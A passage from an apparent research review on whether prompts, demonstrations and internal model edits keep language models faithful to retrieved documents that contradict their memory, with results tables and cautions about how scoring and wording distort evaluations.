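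An experimenter can learn more by changing the order's figure from $150 to $170. If the model still answers $150 with the same citation, the answer didn't come from the order. If it answers $170, the document can determine its answer, but the model may still have relied on memory when memory and the order both gave $150, because either was enough to produce that answer. Settling that question requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

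Where an answer comes from matters to users because documents change. If customs officials raise the allowance next year and the company updates its files, the model that read the figure will report the new one, but the model that relied on memory may still answer $150 while citing an order that contradicts it.

Citations are harder to interpret in long reports because one citation often follows a sentence with several claims. For example, a cited order might support the amount of an allowance but not the reason given for changing it. A reader who checks only the amount would find it correct and could easily assume the reason came from the order too.

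## Which prompts have been shown to help?

Two prompting techniques made earlier models much more faithful to documents that contradicted their memory. One is to ask what the document's narrator thinks, and the other is to give examples whose answers are false but match their passages. Combined with a short instruction, they cut one OpenAI model's reliance on memory from about a third of its answers to 3%. Examples have also led models to decline more unanswerable questions, though one small model then refused many questions it could have answered. Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers and from models that have since been replaced.

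### Asking for Bob's opinion

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested both techniques on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. Their opinion-based prompt presents the document as a statement by a narrator named Bob and asks for Bob's opinion. In one example, they replaced Lady Gaga's name with "Bosco" in a passage about her 2017 Super Bowl show. The table shows the question in both forms, with the passage shortened.

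| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | The show was headlined by Bosco. Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? |
| Opinion-based | Bob said, "The show was headlined by Bosco." Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? |

text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain form and "Bosco" to the opinion-based one.

Zhou and colleagues got the idea from how people answer questions. People can often say from memory who performed at a Super Bowl, but they have to read Bob's statement to know what he thinks. The wording may also help by removing the contradiction. Bob can think Bosco performed even if Lady Gaga did, so the model can report his view without stating anything false.

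The plain prompt had no grounding instruction, which makes the opinion-based prompt look better than it would against a sensible alternative. Adding "based on the given text" to the question cut the memorisation ratio, Longpre and colleagues' measure of reliance on memory, from 35.2% to 16.6%. The opinion-based prompt cut it to 11.0%, which is 5.6 percentage points lower than with the added phrase.

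### Examples with false answers

A counterfactual demonstration is a worked example in which the passage contains a false fact and the sample answer repeats it. For example, one might pair the question "When did the Supreme Court decide *Plessy v. Ferguson*?" with a passage that gives 1869 instead of 1896, and use "1869" as the sample answer. That answer could only come from the passage. An ordinary demonstration with the true date is ambiguous, because a model could produce "1896" from the passage or from memory.

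Zhou and colleagues put up to 16 demonstrations in the prompt, choosing those most similar to the test question. They altered the test passages with Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping method, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. The table gives the memorisation ratios on Natural Questions. A lower ratio means the model was more faithful to the passage. The added instruction was "read the given information and answer the corresponding question".

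| Demonstrations | Prompt | text-davinci-003 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| None | Opinion-based | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| None | Opinion-based with instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Factual | Plain | 53.3% | 41.1% |
| Factual | Opinion-based | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Factual | Opinion-based with instruction | 29.3% | 27.5% |
| Counterfactual | Plain | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Counterfactual | Opinion-based | 3.9% | 6.7% |
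| Counterfactual | Opinion-based with instruction | 3.0% | 5.2% |

Counterfactual demonstrations accounted for most of the reduction. They brought text-davinci-003 down to 7.0% with the plain prompt, and adding the opinion-based wording and instruction lowered it by another four points.

Factual demonstrations taught text-davinci-003 to give short answers but made it less faithful, because it took more answers from memory. The share of its replies that contained the document's answer fell from 59.0% without demonstrations to 43.3% with factual ones, while the share that consisted of that answer alone rose from 6.2% to 35.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that examples about well-known facts encourage a model to skip the passage, since it can answer them without reading.

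The harm from factual demonstrations did not appear in a second task, where the models had to identify the relationship between two people or organisations named in a passage. Factual demonstrations lowered text-davinci-003's ratio slightly, from 22.5% to 20.6%, and Llama-2's from 81.6% to 69.4%. Counterfactual demonstrations lowered the ratios further, to 14.8% and 16.2%.

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that counterfactual demonstrations make a model worse at ordinary questions. When they gave text-davinci-003 unaltered passages, 93.6% of its replies contained the right answer with counterfactual demonstrations, compared with 92.1% without any.

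A developer might see smaller gains, because the demonstrations and test passages came from the same dataset and were altered in the same way. Every counterfactual demonstration had an answer in its passage, so these results don't show whether such examples would make a model less likely to decline when the answer is missing.

### Declining multiple-choice questions

Zhou and colleagues tested refusals separately, using 113 multiple-choice news questions. They added "I don't know" to the choices and marked it as correct for the 50 questions whose retrieved documents lacked the answer. One question asked from which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked to the UK, but the retrieved document was a short biography of an energy campaigner. text-davinci-003 chose "Somalia" under the plain prompt and "I don't know" under the opinion-based prompt.

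| Model | Demonstrations | Prompt | Correct when answerable | Correct when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | Plain | 100% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | None | Opinion-based with instruction | 100% | 87.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Three | Plain | 100% | 73.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Three | Opinion-based with instruction | 100% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | Plain | 88.7% | 14.3% |
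| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | Opinion-based with instruction | 88.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Three | Plain | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Three | Opinion-based with instruction | 43.5% | 91.8% |

text-davinci-003 learned to decline without losing any correct answers. Llama-2 improved with the opinion-based prompt and instruction alone, but the demonstrations then made it refuse too often. Its overall accuracy was 65.8% without them and 64.9% with them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that smaller models read less well and are unsure about many questions, so a prompt that encourages caution turns their uncertain correct answers into refusals.

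This test was easier than declining in open conversation because "I don't know" was always one of the choices. The test was also small, and the wording of the prompt had effects that are hard to explain. The program-generated instruction, "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs", doesn't mention declining, but adding it to the plain prompt without any demonstrations raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 81.6%.

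### Reading-comprehension examples

The demonstrations in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) were more ordinary. They came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension exercises in which each question comes with one short passage containing its answer. None of them showed a refusal. For each test question, a program picked the most similar exercises, ignoring names so that it matched the kind of question rather than its subject.

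The test questions came from Natural Questions and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages, and the prompt included an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. In each cell of the table, the left number is accuracy without demonstrations and the right number is accuracy with three demonstrations.

| Model | Natural Questions, answerable | Natural Questions, unanswerable | WebQuestions, answerable | WebQuestions, unanswerable |
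|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 58.8% → 62.7% | 35.6% → 39.5% | 39.5% → 45.6% | 22.3% → 23.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 67.3% → 67.3% | 31.1% → 42.0% | 58.5% → 59.0% | 21.6% → 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.5% → 42.6% | 45.6% → 67.3% | 26.7% → 26.1% | 31.4% → 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose by more than 20 points on unanswerable questions in both sets and barely fell on answerable ones. But the choice of examples mattered. With three random examples on Natural Questions, its accuracy rose to 70.0% on unanswerable questions but fell to 36.5% on answerable ones. Even with well-chosen examples, Llama and Qwen failed on most unanswerable questions.

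Park and colleagues also tested disagreements between documents, which, unlike knowledge conflicts, need not involve the model's memory. They inserted a false passage among the five and told the model to reply "conflict" if the passages gave different answers. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-70B detected 10.7% of the conflicts without demonstrations and 15.3% with three reading exercises. Replacing one exercise with an example of a conflict raised this to 25.7%. Qwen1.5-72B detected 8.8%, 19.8% and 25.3% under the same three conditions.

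GPT-3.5 Turbo's results stayed between 28.7% and 29.9%. It already reported conflicts readily, and did so wrongly for 17.1% of the Natural Questions items that had no inserted passage. With three reading exercises, this false alarm rate rose to 20.8%.

Park and colleagues asked for a single word or term, cut each reply off after 10 tokens, and counted it as correct if it contained the expected text. A model that began by explaining why it couldn't answer could therefore be marked wrong because it hadn't yet written "unanswerable". The brief answers in the demonstrations may have corrected this, so some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain could come from learning the format rather than from getting better at noticing missing answers.

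### What demonstrations teach

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that demonstrations help when they show the desired behaviour, such as following the passage over memory, and not just the answer format. Their factual and counterfactual examples had the same format, but only the counterfactual ones required the model to prefer the passage. Park and colleagues' conflict examples also support this explanation for Llama and Qwen. Their results on unanswerable questions fit less well, because refusals improved even though the examples contained none. Showing a refusal seems unnecessary when the prompt already describes one, unless the whole gain came from formatting.

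Earlier research had cast doubt on whether models learn anything from the answers in demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on classification and multiple-choice tasks. They gave the models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points.

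Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. Using sentences from an unrelated source as the inputs lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the demonstrations no longer paired inputs with labels, models performed about as well as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mostly help a model recognise a task it can already do, by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the format.

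By that account, Song and colleagues' two examples of cited answers would teach a model how to write a citation but not when to decline to answer. However, Min and colleagues didn't test written answers, and random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new rule. Some random labels are correct by chance and the wrong ones follow no pattern, so the model has no consistent rule to learn in place of the task it recognises.

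Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models a consistent alternative rule by reversing every label in the demonstrations. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. On one set of film reviews, eight correct demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 90.4% to 92.5%, while eight reversed ones lowered it to 47.4%. The reversed demonstrations changed the model's answers, but it chose the reversed label only about half the time, which is roughly chance level, so it hadn't adopted the new rule.

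The prompt still included an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which the examples contradicted. This may have made the reversal harder to learn. Krishna Kumar also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero for the models, but this isn't evidence either way, because the rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, and no prediction can match both.

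Small models can learn from false examples, since Llama-2-7B reached a memorisation ratio of 8.4% in Zhou and colleagues' test. This was probably easier than learning to call a good review "negative", because the model can already copy a name from a passage, whereas the review task requires it to give a familiar word the opposite meaning. Counterfactual demonstrations only have to show the model whether to answer from the passage or from memory, both of which it can already do. Factual demonstrations can't show this because both methods give the same answer.

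Two other experiments are consistent with this interpretation. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) gave three open models demonstrations whose passages agreed with what the models remembered, only to show the answer format. When a passage contradicted their memory, the models still gave the remembered answer 17–27% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tried demonstrations that showed which source to follow, but directly changing the models' internal activity outperformed them by 7%.

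In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) asked each question twice about the same false passage, once with an instruction to follow it and once with an instruction to ignore it. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 88% with 10 demonstrations, compared with about 90% after training on 2,048 examples.

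That success depended on the test resembling the demonstrations. The demonstrations had shown the model which source to use, but it still had to do the reasoning, and its accuracy dropped significantly when it had to combine facts. For example, given that London is in France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, it should answer that Tunis is in France. The model also did poorly at arithmetic with altered numbers, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 after being told that 5 equals 9. Minder and colleagues found that models were generally better at following a passage when it stated the answer outright.

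The same limit applies to declining to answer, because demonstrations, like a stern warning, may not make a model better at recognising missing evidence. This would explain why demonstrations produced so many false refusals in Llama-2 but none in text-davinci-003.

### Evidence from newer models

Few, if any, published studies test whether examples in the prompt help keep the leading models of 2025 and 2026 faithful to retrieved documents. This is true for prompts with a handful of examples and for prompts with hundreds, which older models had no room for. Krishna Kumar's study is recent, but it tests small models on classification rather than on answering from documents. No one has published a comparison of the opinion-based prompt with a firm grounding instruction on current models either.

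Tests of instructions alone are easier to find. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events, each with a true, a false or an uninformative passage. The baseline prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and give whichever answer they believed. The test included 902 questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On these, when told to prioritize the passage, o4-mini gave the false passage's answer 97.3% of the time, up from 82.3% with the baseline prompt. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Like Wu and colleagues, Lai and Huang count these answers as errors, although the answers are faithful to the passage.

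Asking a model to check the passage first was less successful. This prompt told the model to answer only if the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and otherwise to abstain. On questions about older events with a true passage, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% under the baseline to 62.5%, and it abstained on 97.5% of the questions it no longer answered correctly. On the same questions, it accepted the false answer 74.8% of the time, so the check did little to separate good passages from bad ones.

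Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, because a language model wrote the passages and a true passage could mention the answer without clearly supporting it. The baseline also let GPT-5.1 fill such gaps from memory. Still, Lai and Huang's results are a reason to test any "check carefully" instruction on documents that contain the answer as well as documents that don't.

Demonstrations could add little in the simplest conflicts, because the five models Jeripity Venkata tested already scored 100% with a plain instruction to use only the document. They might be more useful for ambiguous passages or near misses, which newer models still handle badly.

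For long answers, the best evidence still supports Tao and colleagues' combined prompt, which used no demonstrations. A counterfactual demonstration of a long report would be harder to write than one with a single false name, because every altered fact would have to stay consistent throughout.

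## Why does an instruction work in one setting and fail in another?

A model responds to everything in its prompt, so the effect of a grounding instruction depends on what surrounds it. Rewording a question moved one model's reliance on memory from 0% to 95%. In another test, paraphrasing only the instruction changed the results by less than two percentage points. The position of the documents, the required reply format and the choice of model also matter. Some apparent failures come from the test itself, because a new prompt can change the format of the answers and cause the scoring program to grade them incorrectly.

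### Average effect and reliability

A prompt's average effect is how much it changes the overall share of faithful answers, and its reliability is how consistently it works across questions, wordings and models. Suppose two wordings of an instruction each keep 90 of 100 answers faithful. If the same ten questions fail with both, the developer can look for what those questions have in common. If a different ten fail, the average is the same, but the developer can't tell from testing one wording which answers to distrust with the other.

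*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) reports an extreme case from a set of multiple-choice medical questions that models answered without documents. Changing the structure of the prompt, for example by shuffling the options, moved overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point but changed the models' answers to more than half of the questions. The models were right less than a third of the time, so many of their answers were probably guesses.

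Stronger models follow instructions more consistently, but they can still fail when a task is reworded or a requirement changes. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 541 tasks that have checkable requirements, such as a minimum word count. They wrote ten related versions of each, some reworded and others with an added or altered requirement. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks. When a task counted only if the model passed all ten versions, the score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%.

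An average can also hide differences between models. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method that increased explanations' adherence to a textbook by 34% on average. The gain for GPT-4o was not statistically significant, so a developer using that model couldn't count on the average improvement.

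### The same conflict in different words

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports the largest wording effects. The researchers used 31 open models, from OpenAI's old GPT-2 to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to repeat a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. Each prompt stated something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. The main test had 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and smaller tests covered subjects such as book authors and company founders.

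The researchers then kept the false sentence and changed only the words after it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital over the false one, across 2,000 prompts.

| Text after "The capital of Poland is London." | Favoured the remembered capital |
|---|---|
| Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | 0.0% |
| The capital of Poland is | 71.0% |
| Of course, the capital of Poland is | 95.0% |

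The model seems completely faithful to the prompt when given the question, but it almost always ignores the false sentence when given "Of course". Qwen3-32B shifted nearly as far, from 2.1% to 95.2%, while the GPT-2 models moved by 7 to 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80 points, but the detailed results include the first model's shift of 95 points.

The two phrasings arguably call for different answers. The question prompts the model to look back at the previous sentence, while "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, so a person finishing that text might also write "Warsaw". None of the prompts resolved this ambiguity with a grounding instruction. The researchers also gave the models raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. Their results show how unstable a model's default can be, but they don't show that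 a change of phrasing would override a clear instruction.

Four other factors affected the results:

- **Model size.** Larger models generally favoured memory more often. Part of the reason is that small models had less to remember. GPT-2 and the smaller models in another family, Pythia, couldn't name the authors of any of the books even without a false statement in the prompt, so their apparent faithfulness on those questions reflects ignorance.
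- **Frequency of the fact.** Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital 10.9% of the time for the countries whose names are rarest in ordinary text and 74.5% for the most common. Seventeen of the 31 models clearly followed this pattern, but Qwen3-32B showed no meaningful difference.
- **Post-training.** This is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It lowered reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3.
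- **Filler text.** The researchers put about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false sentence and the question. Pythia-2.8B then gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same filler lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-weight base version of Ministral-3.

Distance alone does not easily explain the filler result. When the plant-cell text came before the false sentence, leaving that sentence next to the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital only 41% of the time. A passage of similar length that elaborated on the false claim had a more consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to accept it.

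A model can follow a prompt without understanding it. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still chose the named city 97% of the time, compared with 96% before. It was probably repeating a city from the prompt. Pythia-12B took account of the negation, and its rate fell from 51% to 9%. The smaller model would score as more faithful on a test that only counts how often a model gives the document's answer.

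### Changing only the instruction

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested instructions about which source to trust. They gave 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, a question with several passages, one of which they had altered to support a false answer, and varied only the instruction. The strict version told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The soft version told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts.

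The researchers counted how often a model gave the false answer to questions it had answered correctly without documents. The strict prompt raised this rate for every system, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points on three sets of questions. They also tested two paraphrases of each instruction on two models, and none changed the rate by as much as two points. The meaning of the instruction therefore mattered much more here than its exact words.

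The effect was consistent but fairly small. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 gave the false answer about 20% of the time under the strict prompt and 8% under the soft one. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. The results may differ because "primary source" is weaker than "only source". The unaltered passages may also still have contained the true answer, so a model that chose it would be faithful to one of its documents, even though the test counted it as resisting the false one.

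A separate check supports the second explanation. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B other passages that contained neither answer, and under the strict prompt it answered with the false one 64.5% of the time, compared with about 38% in the main test. The check used different questions and a compressed version of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, gave the false answer about 41% of the time under the soft prompt, twice GPT-5.6's rate under the strict prompt. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again. Older models could react even more sharply to a single added rule. For example, the refusal prompt stopped LLaMA-2-7b from answering at all.

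The false answer's influence also depended on its position in the passage and, averaged across the 15 systems, was strongest at the end. Under the strict prompt on the trivia questions, models adopted the false answer 37.0% of the time when it came at the end and 30.3% when it came in the middle, though not every model followed this pattern.

Earlier turns in a conversation also matter, because some models are less likely to follow a document after they have given their own answer. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) examines a related problem in agents that search over several turns. The researchers showed an agent text that answered a slightly altered version of its question, and the agent was most likely to adopt that answer when the text appeared late in the search. Telling GPT-5 mini to check that the evidence met every condition in the question reduced its rate of such errors from 20.7% to 14.3%.

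Paraphrasing an instruction can still matter, despite the results in *RAG-Stress*. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and used a program to count the words. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time when the instruction was "Answer using exactly *N* words", but only 33.8% of the time when it was "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*", although both require the same thing. Compliance was also low, at 36.7%, for a positive sentence that put the number near the end, so the word "avoid" wasn't the only problem.

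Wording also changed which model looked best. In a related test with eleven models, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the usual instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except *N*". Counting words is a different skill from staying within a document, so these results don't give a failure rate for grounding instructions, but they are a reason to test "use only the documents" and "avoid outside information" separately instead of assuming they work equally well.

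### An instruction to use facts that aren't there

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The 125 questions came with facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of prose passages. Each fact linked two items, as in "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo scored each answer from 0 to 1 using a form of F1 that measures how many words it shares with the answer key.

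In one condition, the prompt contained the line "No facts are available" in place of the facts. The models scored 0.299 when a plain prompt told them to answer as best they could. They scored 0.035 when told to answer "using only the provided facts", and 0.019 when that instruction was rephrased. The models could answer some of these questions from memory, but they almost never did when told to use only the provided facts.

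This is a success for faithfulness, since a model with no facts can obey the instruction only by declining to answer. Canedo cautions that the result comes from an evaluation that withheld the facts, so it doesn't show how many answers would be lost by using the instruction in a working system, where the search normally returns something.

This misled Canedo in an early version of the study, which compared models given both the facts and the strict instruction with models given neither. The models given both scored 0.082 lower on questions that required three links between facts and 0.338 lower on questions that required four. Canedo took the lower scores as evidence that the facts interfered with reasoning.

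Canedo's original comparison was unfair because only the models without facts were allowed to answer from memory. The supplied facts were also incomplete for many of the harder questions, so a model that obeyed the instruction could lose marks for declining to answer. When Canedo gave both groups the strict instruction, the facts raised the score by 0.268 on three-link questions and by 0.147 on four-link ones, though the four-link result comes from only 12 questions and isn't statistically significant. Canedo retracted the original finding, but the new comparison doesn't prove that supplied facts never hurt.

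Developers most want to know how much the instruction reduces accuracy when the facts are correct. Canedo tried to measure this by comparing the strict prompt with a permissive one that also let models use their own knowledge. But the strict prompt also required replies to begin with "Answer:" and list the supporting facts, while the permissive prompt left the format open.

The scoring program searched for the "Answer:" line and, if there was none, tried to extract an answer from the prose. With this second step, the strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045. Without it, the strict prompt appeared to raise F1 by 0.039, because many answers to the permissive prompt lost marks. Both results were statistically significant, although they came from the same replies. Testing more questions wouldn't settle which was right, because the difference came from how the program extracted the answers.

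### How a scoring effect can look like a change in faithfulness

Canedo found another error in how citations were scored. One version of the prompt presented the facts in Cypher, a database language that gives each item a short code. Models often cited the codes, but the scoring program looked for full names and marked these citations as unsupported. Rescoring the same answers with this error corrected raised the Cypher version's faithfulness score from 0.686 to 0.839.

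An evaluation can also miss a real improvement. *MuninAI* (2026) compares ordinary RAG with a system that retrieves passages at several stages. The log omitted some of those passages, so the judge couldn't check claims against them, and the two systems appeared equally faithful. When the log was complete, the multi-stage system scored 0.627 with one model, compared to 0.290 for ordinary RAG.

Rigid scoring can also make models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When another language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point.

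Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. But human graders still found that wording affected whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions they checked. Scoring also can't easily explain Zhan and colleagues' results, because a program counted words the same way for every prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared probabilities in some tests, but the resulting estimates of how often models relied on memory closely matched those based on the models' written answers.

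A language model is a more flexible judge than a text search, but it adds its own uncertainty. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had Claude Opus 4.7 rescore 220 examples for faithfulness after GPT-5.1 had judged them. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.44. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different absolute scores but ranked the main RAG systems in the same order. A small difference between two studies may therefore come from their using different judges, and it is safer to compare results scored by the same judge.

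### What a fair test holds fixed

To isolate a grounding instruction, a researcher has to separate it from the reply format. This takes four prompts:

| | Reply in any form | Reply must begin with "Answer:" and list evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May use its own knowledge | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| Must use only the supplied facts | Prompt C | Prompt D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the effect of the restriction. Comparing A with B, or C with D, shows the effect of the format. Canedo compared A with D, which mixes the two effects. Canedo recommends a design like this one and a check that the scoring program reads both formats equally well.

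Comparing conditions requires using the same questions in each. In another part of the study, Canedo varied the number of supplied facts and found that it made no measurable difference on the 77 questions that all the versions shared. Models did best overall with 25 facts, but that version had left out many of the harder questions.

The documents, their order, any earlier conversation and the limit on the length of the reply should also stay the same. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini returned no visible text in 971 of Canedo's trials because their reasoning had used up the limit. A scorer could easily have counted those blank replies as refusals. A stricter prompt that made the models reason for longer would then have seemed to make them more cautious. Canedo reran the trials with a higher limit.

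After isolating the instruction, a researcher measures its reliability by changing the other conditions one at a time. Zhan and colleagues suggest reporting the average result, the result for the worst wording, and the gap between the best and worst wordings. For a grounding instruction, researchers could report the same measures while varying the length and position of the documents and whether they contain the answer.

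## What happens inside the model when memory and document compete?

When a document contradicts a model's memory, some parts of the model raise the score of the document's answer and others raise the score of the remembered one. The model usually writes the answer with the higher total. A grounding instruction can shift the balance towards the document, but the memory stays in the weights, so the model may still answer the next question from memory. The best evidence comes from experiments that change parts of small open models. In one, the model took 86% of its answers from the prompt after researchers adjusted a single component, up from 26%. These experiments explain little about why models answer when they should decline, because the documents used almost always contain an answer.

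### One question, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the numbers already there.

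Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced this process in two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked components and connections in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In their account, early feed-forward layers add facts the model associates with "Poland". Information about the question then moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, context heads copy "London" to that position from the document, and memory heads bring "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland".

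The model finally converts the numbers at the last position into a score for every token it knows. Those numbers are the sum of everything the components added, so each token's score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. If London's total is L, Warsaw's is W and no other token has a realistic chance, then

p(London) = e^L / (e^L + e^W)

The scores in this table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

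| Situation | London's score, copied from the document | Warsaw's score, recalled from memory | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Instruction strengthens copying | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Instruction strengthens copying, but the fact is better known | 6 | 7 | 27% |
| Instruction weakens recall | 3 | 1 | 88% |

Strengthening the copying raises London's probability from 27% to 88%, even though Warsaw's score stays at 4. A model that always writes the top-scoring token would switch from Warsaw to London, so a modest internal change can look like a complete change in behaviour. If the fact is better known and memory adds 7 to Warsaw's score, the same instruction isn't enough.

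An instruction could also work by weakening recall. London's probability is again 88%, so the answers alone don't reveal which of the two happened.

### Turning heads up, down and off

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output favoured the remembered city over the city in the prompt. Because this calculation doesn't show whether the answer depends on a head's output, they also multiplied the output of selected heads by various factors and checked whether the answers changed.

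Multiplying one memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. This is causal evidence that changing this one head can change the model's answer. But the negative factor reverses the head's output rather than just switching it off, so the head lowers the score of the remembered city. The effect may therefore be much larger than the head's normal contribution. Amplifying the same head's output had a weaker effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

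The head was also specialised for recalling places. The tokens it promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and adjusting it did not work as a general switch between memory and document. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to other facts, such as which company makes a computer chip, the model answered less often from memory and also less often from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues looked for heads with a more general role. They replaced the document's answer with a blank token, recorded each head's output, and inserted one head's recorded output into a normal run. The change in the two answers' scores showed which source that head favoured. Across eight models with up to 13 billion weights, switching off the heads that most favoured the document raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off those that most favoured memory raised the use of the document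 from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads they chose using questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents.

They also compared switching off heads to prompting the model to use the document. The table shows how often two of the models gave the document's answer.

| Model and form of the document | No change | Prompt | Heads switched off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
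| GPT-2 XL, one sentence | 40.8% | 87.5% | 68.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, rewritten as a passage | 52.8% | 75.2% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, one sentence | 53.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, rewritten as a passage | 4.0% | 2.2% | 73.4% | 85.3% |

LLaMA2-7B almost never gave the passage's answer, with or without the prompt, but switching off some of its attention heads raised the rate to 73.4%. The model could evidently extract the answer from the passage, but its memory overrode it.

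The prompt might work better in an assistant, because these eight models were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Prompting GPT-2 XL to answer from its own memory had the opposite effect, cutting its remembered answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. Removing heads also helped less in more realistic conditions. With five retrieved passages and questions from Natural Questions, it improved recall of the correct answer by an average of 6.2%. The researchers didn't test what other abilities the models lost when the heads were removed.

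Some attention heads that favour memory work by suppressing the word that would be copied from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that the heads supporting the true fact in GPT-2 small mostly attend to the false word in the prompt. Disabling two of them reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. In the Poland example, such a head would lower London's score instead of raising Warsaw's.

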